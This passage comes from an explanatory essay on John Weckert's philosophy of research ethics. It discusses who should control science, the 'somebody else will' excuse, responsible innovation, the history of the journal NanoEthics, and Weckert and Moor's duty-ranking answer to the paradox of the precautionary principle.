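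Basing the duty on professional status is also awkward, because Weckert and Adeney later had doubts about the idea of a profession. A better basis would be the view Weckert and Lucas took from Goodin in 2013, that we owe more to people who are vulnerable to us. The public is vulnerable to the results of research whether or not researchers count as professionals.

### Who would stop the work

Somebody must decide whether a party has met a burden of proof. Deborah Johnson had argued that prohibiting knowledge can be justifiable, but that nobody is in a position to do it, as God was in the Garden of Eden. The philosopher Marcello Pera considered who should supervise science. He rejected the state because it would threaten freedom, and scientists because they would serve their own interests. He also rejected committees of experts, because there are no experts in ethics and because scientists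 would feel less responsible. He concluded that everyone should supervise science. Weckert finds this unsatisfactory, since everyone could decide only through constant referendums, which are unworkable, or through the state, which Pera had rejected.

Weckert thinks the state and scientists are the most plausible candidates to control science, and he prefers scientists. Because governments can easily abuse that control, and have done so, he wants them involved only in extreme circumstances. Otherwise, he thinks researchers and developers should decide for themselves what to work on and accept that they are accountable for the results.

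Letting scientists decide does not fit his rule well. The rule describes a dispute between two sides, and one of them would also be the judge. The researchers would rule on whether the case against their own project was good enough to shift the burden of proof, then on whether their own evidence of safety was good enough to shift it back. Pera's objection about self-interest applies here, and Weckert says little more in reply than that self-regulation could work. The rule also cannot always be enforced. Suppose a project is dangerous but not extremely so, and its supporters fail to show that it is safe. Under the rule they must stop, but if they carry on, nobody, including the state, has the authority to make them stop.

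One could leave the rule to each researcher's conscience, as advice to treat a serious warning as a reason to stop until they have answered it. That suits Weckert's conclusion and his closing quotation from the philosopher Barry Allen, who thought better scientific education would do more than any prohibition. But it requires much less than a rule about burdens of proof seems to, and Weckert's later survey of the computing industry gave little reason to rely on ethics education. Alternatively, scientists from outside a project could judge it, as ethics committees judge experiments on people. This would reduce the conflict of interest without giving the decision to the state. The outside scientists would still have to choose their criteria, though, and Baltimore's point about ideology would apply to those criteria.

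### What Weckert said about artificial intelligence

In his abstract, Weckert promises "particular reference to research in artificial intelligence", but at the end of the paper he says he has considered the issues generally and not specifically in relation to IT. He takes several examples from artificial intelligence, including speech recognition and the humanlike machines, but does not examine the field's likely effects. He calls his general treatment a necessary first step, and wants people in computing to discuss consequences as openly as people already did in genetic engineering.

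Weckert said somewhat more about the subject when he discussed very small and powerful computers. He planned to ask at a forum in Sydney in November 2000 whether computers that behaved like humans would have moral rights and responsibilities, according to Charles Sturt University's *Small things, big problems?* (2000). He raised the question again in a conference abstract for *Lilliputian Computer Ethics*, an essay published in 2002, and added that implants that improve memory or reasoning might blur the distinction between human and machine. He called Joy's position "a little strong" given the possible benefits to medicine and the environment. He thought a halt to research might be extravagant but still wanted to examine which controls were justified.

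A machine without free will fails Weckert's third condition for accountability, so it cannot be accountable for what it does. It might still have rights, since infants have rights and nobody holds them accountable.

Weckert later wrote a chapter on trusting software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. He has made no known public statement on current AI systems such as large language models.

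### "If we don't, somebody else will"

Baltimore's point that forbidden knowledge may emerge anyway resembles the common excuse that refusing to work on a dubious project would achieve nothing because others would do it. In *A problem with societal desirability as a component of responsible research*, Weckert, Rodriguez Valdes and Soltanzadeh (2016) discuss this argument as a difficulty for responsible research and innovation (RRI), a European policy approach under which research should be ethically acceptable and socially desirable.

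René von Schomberg, a leading advocate of RRI, defines responsible innovation as a transparent process in which innovators and others in society respond to one another's concerns about the ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability of an innovation and its products. He includes desirability because, he argues in *Why Responsible Innovation?* (2019), governments check new products for safety, quality and efficacy but leave the benefits to the market. The market neglects malaria, for example, because medicines for diseases in rich countries make more money.

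Weckert and colleagues object that "societal desirability" is ambiguous and, more importantly, unclear in scope. What is desirable for one society may be bad for the global community, and sometimes the world would be better off if that society abstained. They concentrate on a more complex situation, in which a project is desirable for a society but ethically unacceptable, and the world would be no better off if the society abstained.

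Suppose a country could develop a surveillance system that foreign governments would use against their critics. Supporters say that a rival country will build the system if theirs does not, so the critics will suffer either way. They argue that refusing would only give the rival the jobs and income, and conclude that their country may go ahead.

Weckert and colleagues argue that societal desirability lends support to this kind of argument, and the surveillance example suggests how it could. If others will build the system anyway, that is at most a reason to think refusing is pointless. Supporters still need a reason to build it, and they can cite the benefit to their own society. If a policy counts such benefits as part of what makes innovation responsible, supporters can present their self-interest as responsibility. Von Schomberg's definition also requires ethical acceptability, but it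 does not say which requirement takes priority when the two conflict.

In 2001 Weckert answered Baltimore by saying that a ban at least makes harmful knowledge less likely. That answer fails here, because the case assumes that abstaining would do no good. His conditions for accountability are more useful. The people who build the system help to cause the harm, know about it, and are free to refuse, even if a rival would have done the same. So the argument may show that refusing is futile, but that doesn't clear the builders of blame.

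The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job developing them, and knows that a more enthusiastic chemist will take it if he does not. Williams objected that a theory based only on outcomes leaves out the fact that George himself would be doing the work.

Another response is to doubt that somebody else will do the work. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, advises mathematicians whose employers use this argument. He points out that nothing guarantees a replacement, so the employer can truthfully say only that somebody else might do the job. Few people have the necessary training, and a new team may struggle to take over technical work if nobody from the old one will explain it. Even a delay can prevent harm, since a digital weapon may be usable only for a short time and new management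 may cancel a surveillance project. He also suggests that colleagues agree in advance on what they will not build.

Chiodo's points make the situation that worried Weckert and colleagues look less common. These points are more persuasive within a company than between countries, because a rival state may have its own specialists and may not have an agreement with anyone.

It may also help to define desirability more carefully. In *Responsible, Inclusive Innovation and the Nano-Divide*, Schroeder, Dalton-Brown and colleagues (2016) also found the term poorly defined, and proposed that an innovation is societally desirable if it can benefit all human beings without discrimination. By that standard the surveillance system is not desirable, however much the country earns from it, and its supporters can no longer appeal to RRI. But Schroeder and colleagues also report that the European Commission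 links RRI to economic competitiveness, which gives governments a reason to keep counting national benefits. Von Schomberg looks instead to public values already stated in treaties and constitutions. This would rule out some projects that are merely popular, but a society would still be judging its research by its own documents, which people elsewhere who bear the consequences had no part in writing.

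## Nanotechnology, precaution and the journal NanoEthics

Nanotechnology was one of the three fields in Joy's warning of 2000 and became one of Weckert's main subjects soon afterwards. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines it as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where unusual phenomena allow new applications. Some of these phenomena follow from geometry. A sphere's surface area divided by its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so a given amount of material has more surface to react with its surroundings when its particles are smaller. Allhoff (2007), in *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics*, gives the example of a Samsung washing machine that used silver nanoparticles to kill bacteria.

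Optimists hoped nanotechnology would help with clean water, global warming, public health and terrorism, according to SERC's *Nanoethics ethics for technologies that converge at the nanoscale* (2007). Pessimists feared new weapons of mass destruction, unforeseen damage to health and the environment, loss of privacy, and "grey goo", the imagined result of tiny machines copying themselves without limit. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004) described the field's ambition as moving from reading nature, as the Human Genome Project did, to rewriting it.

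Some early problems were more mundane. Allhoff reports that the safety data sheets for carbon nanotubes were identical to those for graphite, although the two have very different properties. The US Environmental Protection Agency classified Samsung's washing machine as a pesticide, amid worries that its silver would collect in treatment plants and kill the bacteria that clean wastewater. Samsung could escape the classification if it stopped advertising that the machine killed bacteria.

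### Work with James Moor

James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher, thought the basic job of computer ethics was to find out where new policies are needed, clear up confused concepts, and then formulate the policies and justify them ethically. He called computers "malleable" because people can put them to uses that existing rules do not cover. *Policies for a 'nanosociety'* also describes nanotechnology as malleable. In his chapter for the 2008 volume that Weckert edited with van den Hoven, Moor wrote that technological revolutions "do not arrive fully mature" (quoted in Beyleveld 2009). If so, ethicists can start work while a technology is still taking shape, though they will have to revise their conclusions as it develops.

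Moor and Weckert were using the word "nanoethics" by 2003. They published a paper on precaution in 2006, and in 2007 they edited *Nanoethics: The Social and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* with Fritz Allhoff and Patrick Lin. Allhoff taught at Western Michigan University and held a post at CAPPE, and Lin was research director of the Nanoethics Group, a think tank in California. The book has chapters on nanotechnology's risks and its effects in developing countries. Wikipedia lists MIT Press as the publisher, but Allhoff cites it as a Wiley book.

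Weckert sat on the steering committee of a nanotechnology project that Australia's National Academies Forum ran in the mid-2000s. Tegart prepared the project's report.

### The journal NanoEthics

Springer launched *NanoEthics* in mid-2007 with Weckert as editor-in-chief. It was the first journal devoted to the ethics of nanotechnology, according to Chemistry World's *Nanotechnology gets its first ethics journal*. Its subtitle was "Ethics for Technologies that Converge at the Nanoscale".

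In his first editorial, which the *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported in *The debut issue of "Nanoethics"* (2007), Weckert asked whether there was one nanotechnology or several, and what any separate nanotechnologies had in common. He wanted the journal to examine such questions as well as the likely effects of the technologies. He thought many of the issues were urgent, including privacy, because nanotechnology would make surveillance more sophisticated. In Springer's press release, *Nanoethics* (2007), he said the journal's subject matter also included the uncertainties about nanoethics itself. According to *Nanoethics Journal* (2007), he told Voice of America that this was the best time to anticipate problems because most nanotechnologies were still at an early stage.

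Springer advertised the journal as "the watchdog of a new technology", an ambitious role for an academic journal, which can publish warnings but has no power over laboratories or manufacturers. The journal's original statement of focus, which still appears in its *Aims and scope*, is more modest. It covers health, human enhancement, the distribution of costs and benefits, and threats to culture and political stability. It also includes general questions that Weckert had been writing about since 2000, such as whether technology is morally neutral and how society should control scientific research.

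Weckert invited Christopher Coenen, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, to succeed him. Coenen began to take over around 2013, although the issues published that year were still largely Weckert's work. By 2017 the journal had a broader subtitle, "Studies of New and Emerging Technologies". That March, in *Visions Making Sense of the Present and Co-Creating the Future*, Coenen (2017) announced ten new editorial board members, including von Schomberg, the advocate of responsible innovation.

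In *Changes*, Coenen (2022) introduced the journal's last issue in the traditional format. It contained articles on gene editing, virtual reality, Turkish data protection rules and the historical roots of quantum technologies, a piece of fiction, and the journal's first interview, with the Chinese philosopher of technology Yuan Deyu. From January 2023 all new articles were free to read, authors' institutions or funders paid the publication fee, and topical collections replaced special issues. Coenen also promised readers an article that Weckert had co-written. The NanoEthics home page listed Coenen as editor-in-chief and reported 186,795 downloads for 2023.

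The journal reached its twentieth volume in 2026. That February it published *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026), which examined the oversight of research on artificial intelligence in health care, extended reality, gene editing and biobanks. None of these is primarily nanotechnology, so the journal now covers more than its name suggests.

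### Whether nanotechnology raised new moral questions

Critics doubted from the start that nanoethics was needed. In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper described people with a large but vague idea trying to "midwife" a new academic discipline. Chemistry World reported that even the contributors to the first issue of *NanoEthics* broadly agreed that bioethics and computer ethics had already covered many of the field's issues, including privacy, safety and machine intelligence.

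Allhoff made the most detailed case against the field's independence in Weckert's journal. He began with the definition of nanotechnology, because nanoethics can be no clearer than the technology it studies. The upper limit of 100 nanometres is a convention, and little changes at 110. A nanowire is thin enough to qualify but may be far longer than the limit. Some baseball bats contain carbon nanotubes, which make them stronger, but hitting a ball is not a novel application.

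Allhoff then examined the moral issues and found none unique to nanotechnology. Some people replied that nanotechnology would make familiar problems so much bigger that existing moral theories could not deal with them, but he was sceptical of this too. He thought nanoethics had a practical justification but no subject matter of its own, and concluded that nanotechnology still deserved ethical attention and public discussion.

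The field's defenders mostly argued that its questions were urgent. Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, pointed out that nanotechnology made microscopic robots, implanted chips and invisible materials more realistic, and Lin thought this made old questions more urgent. Allhoff could accept this, because a question can become urgent without being new. Weckert remarked that the distinction between the biological and the non-biological starts to break down at the nanoscale, which is a better candidate for a new question. But bioethicists already discuss pacemakers and artificial organs, so this too may be a harder version of an old question.

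Claims of novelty also had political uses. Rob Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, observed in the first issue that nanoscientists called their work revolutionary when they saw commercial opportunities, but when regulation came up they said that nanotechnology had been around for centuries and needed little regulation. Ethicists also stood to benefit from claims of novelty, and Allhoff suspected that many of the field's acronyms existed to impress funding bodies.

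Later developments mostly support Allhoff. *NanoEthics* survived by covering other technologies, which suggests that its methods did not depend on the nanoscale. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) argue that people working on the ethics of quantum technologies can learn from earlier cases such as nanotechnology. There is also still a practical need for work on nanotechnology itself. Jeffcoat and colleagues (2023), writing in an Australian law journal, valued the global industry at US$42.2 billion and argued that the permissive regulation that enabled its growth now threatens to undo it.

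### The precautionary principle and its paradox

Regulators of nanotechnology had to decide how to respond to possible harms that nobody had yet proven. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded possible harm because scientific proof was lacking, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

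Steve Clarke (2009) compares three versions of the precautionary principle in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Clarke calls this a weak version. It prevents regulators from ignoring unproven risks but otherwise lets them use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the probable costs and benefits of each option.

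A 1994 conference on the protection of the seas adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it, whatever its benefits, if the worst possible outcome is serious enough. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on those who propose a potentially harmful activity, and can be weak or strong depending on how much they have to prove. Weckert's 2001 rule was more lenient towards researchers, because opponents had to make their case before the burden shifted.

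Critics argue that the strong version contradicts itself. According to *Precautions & nature*, this version forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because regulation always creates risks of its own. Clarke cites an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Strict testing of a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but if the drug works, people will die while they wait for it.

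In "The Precautionary Principle in Nanotechnology" (2006), Weckert and Moor set out the paradox in five steps, which Clarke reproduces:

1. An action might have a bad effect.
2. The precautionary principle therefore calls for a remedy, which is not to take the action.
3. But suppose the action also has a good effect, because it eliminates some other harm.
4. The remedy prevents this good effect, so the remedy leads to harm as well.
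5. If the principle rules out the action because it causes harm, it should also rule out the remedy.

The steps are inconsistent about how certain the two harms are. In step 1 the action only *might* do harm, while in step 3 its benefit is assumed to be certain. By step 5 the harm from the action is assumed to be certain too. The paradox does not depend on this slip, since a strong principle counts possible harms from both acting and not acting, but the slip matters for the solution.

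### Ranking the duties

Weckert and Moor's solution is to ask what kind of duty each option would breach. A negative duty is a duty not to harm anyone, and a positive duty is a duty to do good. They took a third kind from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, the intermediate duty, which is a duty to avert harm that one's own past conduct may cause.

Clarke explains the differences with the example of a drowning child. A passer-by who could easily save the child but doesn't try fails in a positive duty. Someone who causes the child to drown breaches a negative duty, which is worse. Someone who had earlier removed a sign warning of deep water has an intermediate duty to rescue the child, which is stronger than the passer-by's.

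Weckert and Moor rank negative duties highest, then intermediate duties, then positive ones. When the precautionary principle seems to forbid both taking an action and not taking it, one should avoid breaking the higher duty. In the standard version of this paradox, the action would cause harm, while the remedy would only withhold a benefit, so the principle applies only to the action.

In a hypothetical case, an industrial solvent has polluted the groundwater under a town and is making some residents ill. The water authority could inject iron nanoparticles to break the solvent down, but the particles might spread and harm people who use wells farther away. A strong precautionary principle forbids both injecting the particles, because they might harm the well users, and doing nothing, because the solvent would keep harming the town's residents.

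Suppose a company that no longer exists spilled the solvent. The authority then has a positive duty to help the town and a negative duty not to harm the well users, so it should not inject the particles. If the authority spilled the solvent itself, its duty to the town is intermediate, which is stronger than a positive duty. But this duty still ranks below the duty to the well users, so the authority still should not inject the particles.

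The ranking gives an answer, but it leaves out how likely the harm is and how many people it would affect. The residents are already ill, while the well users may never become ill. A duty not to harm people is also different from a duty never to expose them to any risk, which would forbid driving. Weckert and Moor therefore need to explain which risks are serious enough to breach a negative duty.

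### Clarke's objections

Clarke accepts that the ranking resolves some instances of the paradox, but argues that it gives no answer when both options would breach the same kind of duty. He takes his example from the philosopher Neil Manson, who considered whether the United States should comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Americans have contributed heavily to climate change, so their government has an intermediate duty to comply. But compliance might cause economic hardship and massive civil unrest. Clarke holds the government significantly responsible for the social conditions that would make people respond this way, so it also seems to have an intermediate duty not to comply.

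The second of these duties is more doubtful, because a government could cut emissions and also protect people from the worst of the hardship. It is also unclear whether both duties are intermediate. One could say that the government would breach a negative duty either way, by harming its citizens directly if it enforces the cuts, or by harming people abroad if it allows emissions to continue. The two duties would still be of the same kind, but people who classify them differently could get different answers from the same ranking.

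The constructed case can be changed to produce a clearer tie. Suppose the authority both spilled the solvent and injected the particles before anyone knew about the danger to the wells, and can now protect only the town or the wells. It has an intermediate duty to each group, so the ranking does not help it choose.

Clarke also denies that a higher duty always outweighs a lower one. He imagines a curious civilian who tries to help somebody defuse a bomb and is about to set it off. The only way to stop him is to knock him unconscious with a rock. Clarke thinks the positive duty to save many lives outweighs the negative duty not to hurt the civilian. The example is not ideal, because the civilian is himself the danger and would probably die in the explosion. The groundwater case raises the same problem without this complication. If the solvent were killing hundreds of residents and the particles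 had a slight chance of giving one well user a rash, few people would think the authority had to leave the residents to die.

Clarke argues that if duties have to be weighed case by case, the ranking loses much of its attraction as a simple test. Officials would have to make a delicate and possibly controversial moral judgement before they could apply the principle. This makes the principle harder to use but not paradoxical, because a rule that requires judgement can still be consistent. On this point, Weckert and Moor could give up the simple test and still claim that the paradox has a solution.

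Clarke's last objection is that Weckert and Moor cannot rely on Pogge for their full ranking of duties. In the passage they quote, Pogge says only that intermediate duties are more stringent than positive ones. He does not compare intermediate duties with negative ones, and he insists elsewhere in the article that neither kind always takes priority over positive duties. Weckert and Moor could still defend the full ranking themselves. In the constructed case, the missing comparison matters if the authority spilled the solvent, because Pogge's passage does not settle whether the town or the well users come first.

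### Later defences of precaution

Weckert and Moor both commented on Clarke's chapter before it appeared, and Weckert continued to defend the precautionary principle. *In defence of the precautionary principle* (Weckert, 2010), a paper for an engineering conference in Wollongong, examined the charge of paradox in some depth and rejected it. *In Defense of the Precautionary Principle* (Weckert, 2012) called the principle both a moral ideal and a practical guide. In it, Weckert conceded that people can never be sure they have chosen the best way to prevent a future harm, but he considered the principle coherent and useful "if formulated and applied carefully". This condition allows for the judgement that Clarke thought unavoidable.

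The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different solution in 2006, based on John Rawls's maximin rule. A decision maker following this rule chooses the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad. Because the rule compares options, it cannot forbid all of them. Gardiner limits it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision maker cares little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could have unacceptable results.

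Clarke agrees that this avoids the paradox, but thinks it covers too few cases. For example, people often appeal to precaution against genetically modified crops. They care about the promised benefit, a secure food supply, but doubt that the crops will provide it.

The paradox is also less severe if precaution can mean something milder than a ban. An analysis of synthetic nanoparticles for the Swiss ethics committee EKAH (2007) recommended different measures for free particles and for particles bound into a material. Some were prohibitions and others only reduced the risk, but all were temporary and were to be revised as knowledge improved. In the groundwater case, the authority could inject a small quantity and monitor the soil between the town and the wells. The residents would still suffer from the delay, as patients do in Sunstein's drug example, but they would not lose the benefit altogether.

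Philosophers still disagree about whether the precautionary principle can be made both coherent and useful. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, published in *Risk Analysis*, conjectures that it can serve as a coherent decision rule. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, look for a political justification. They note that many national and international regulations mention the principle, but critics still find current formulations too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions.
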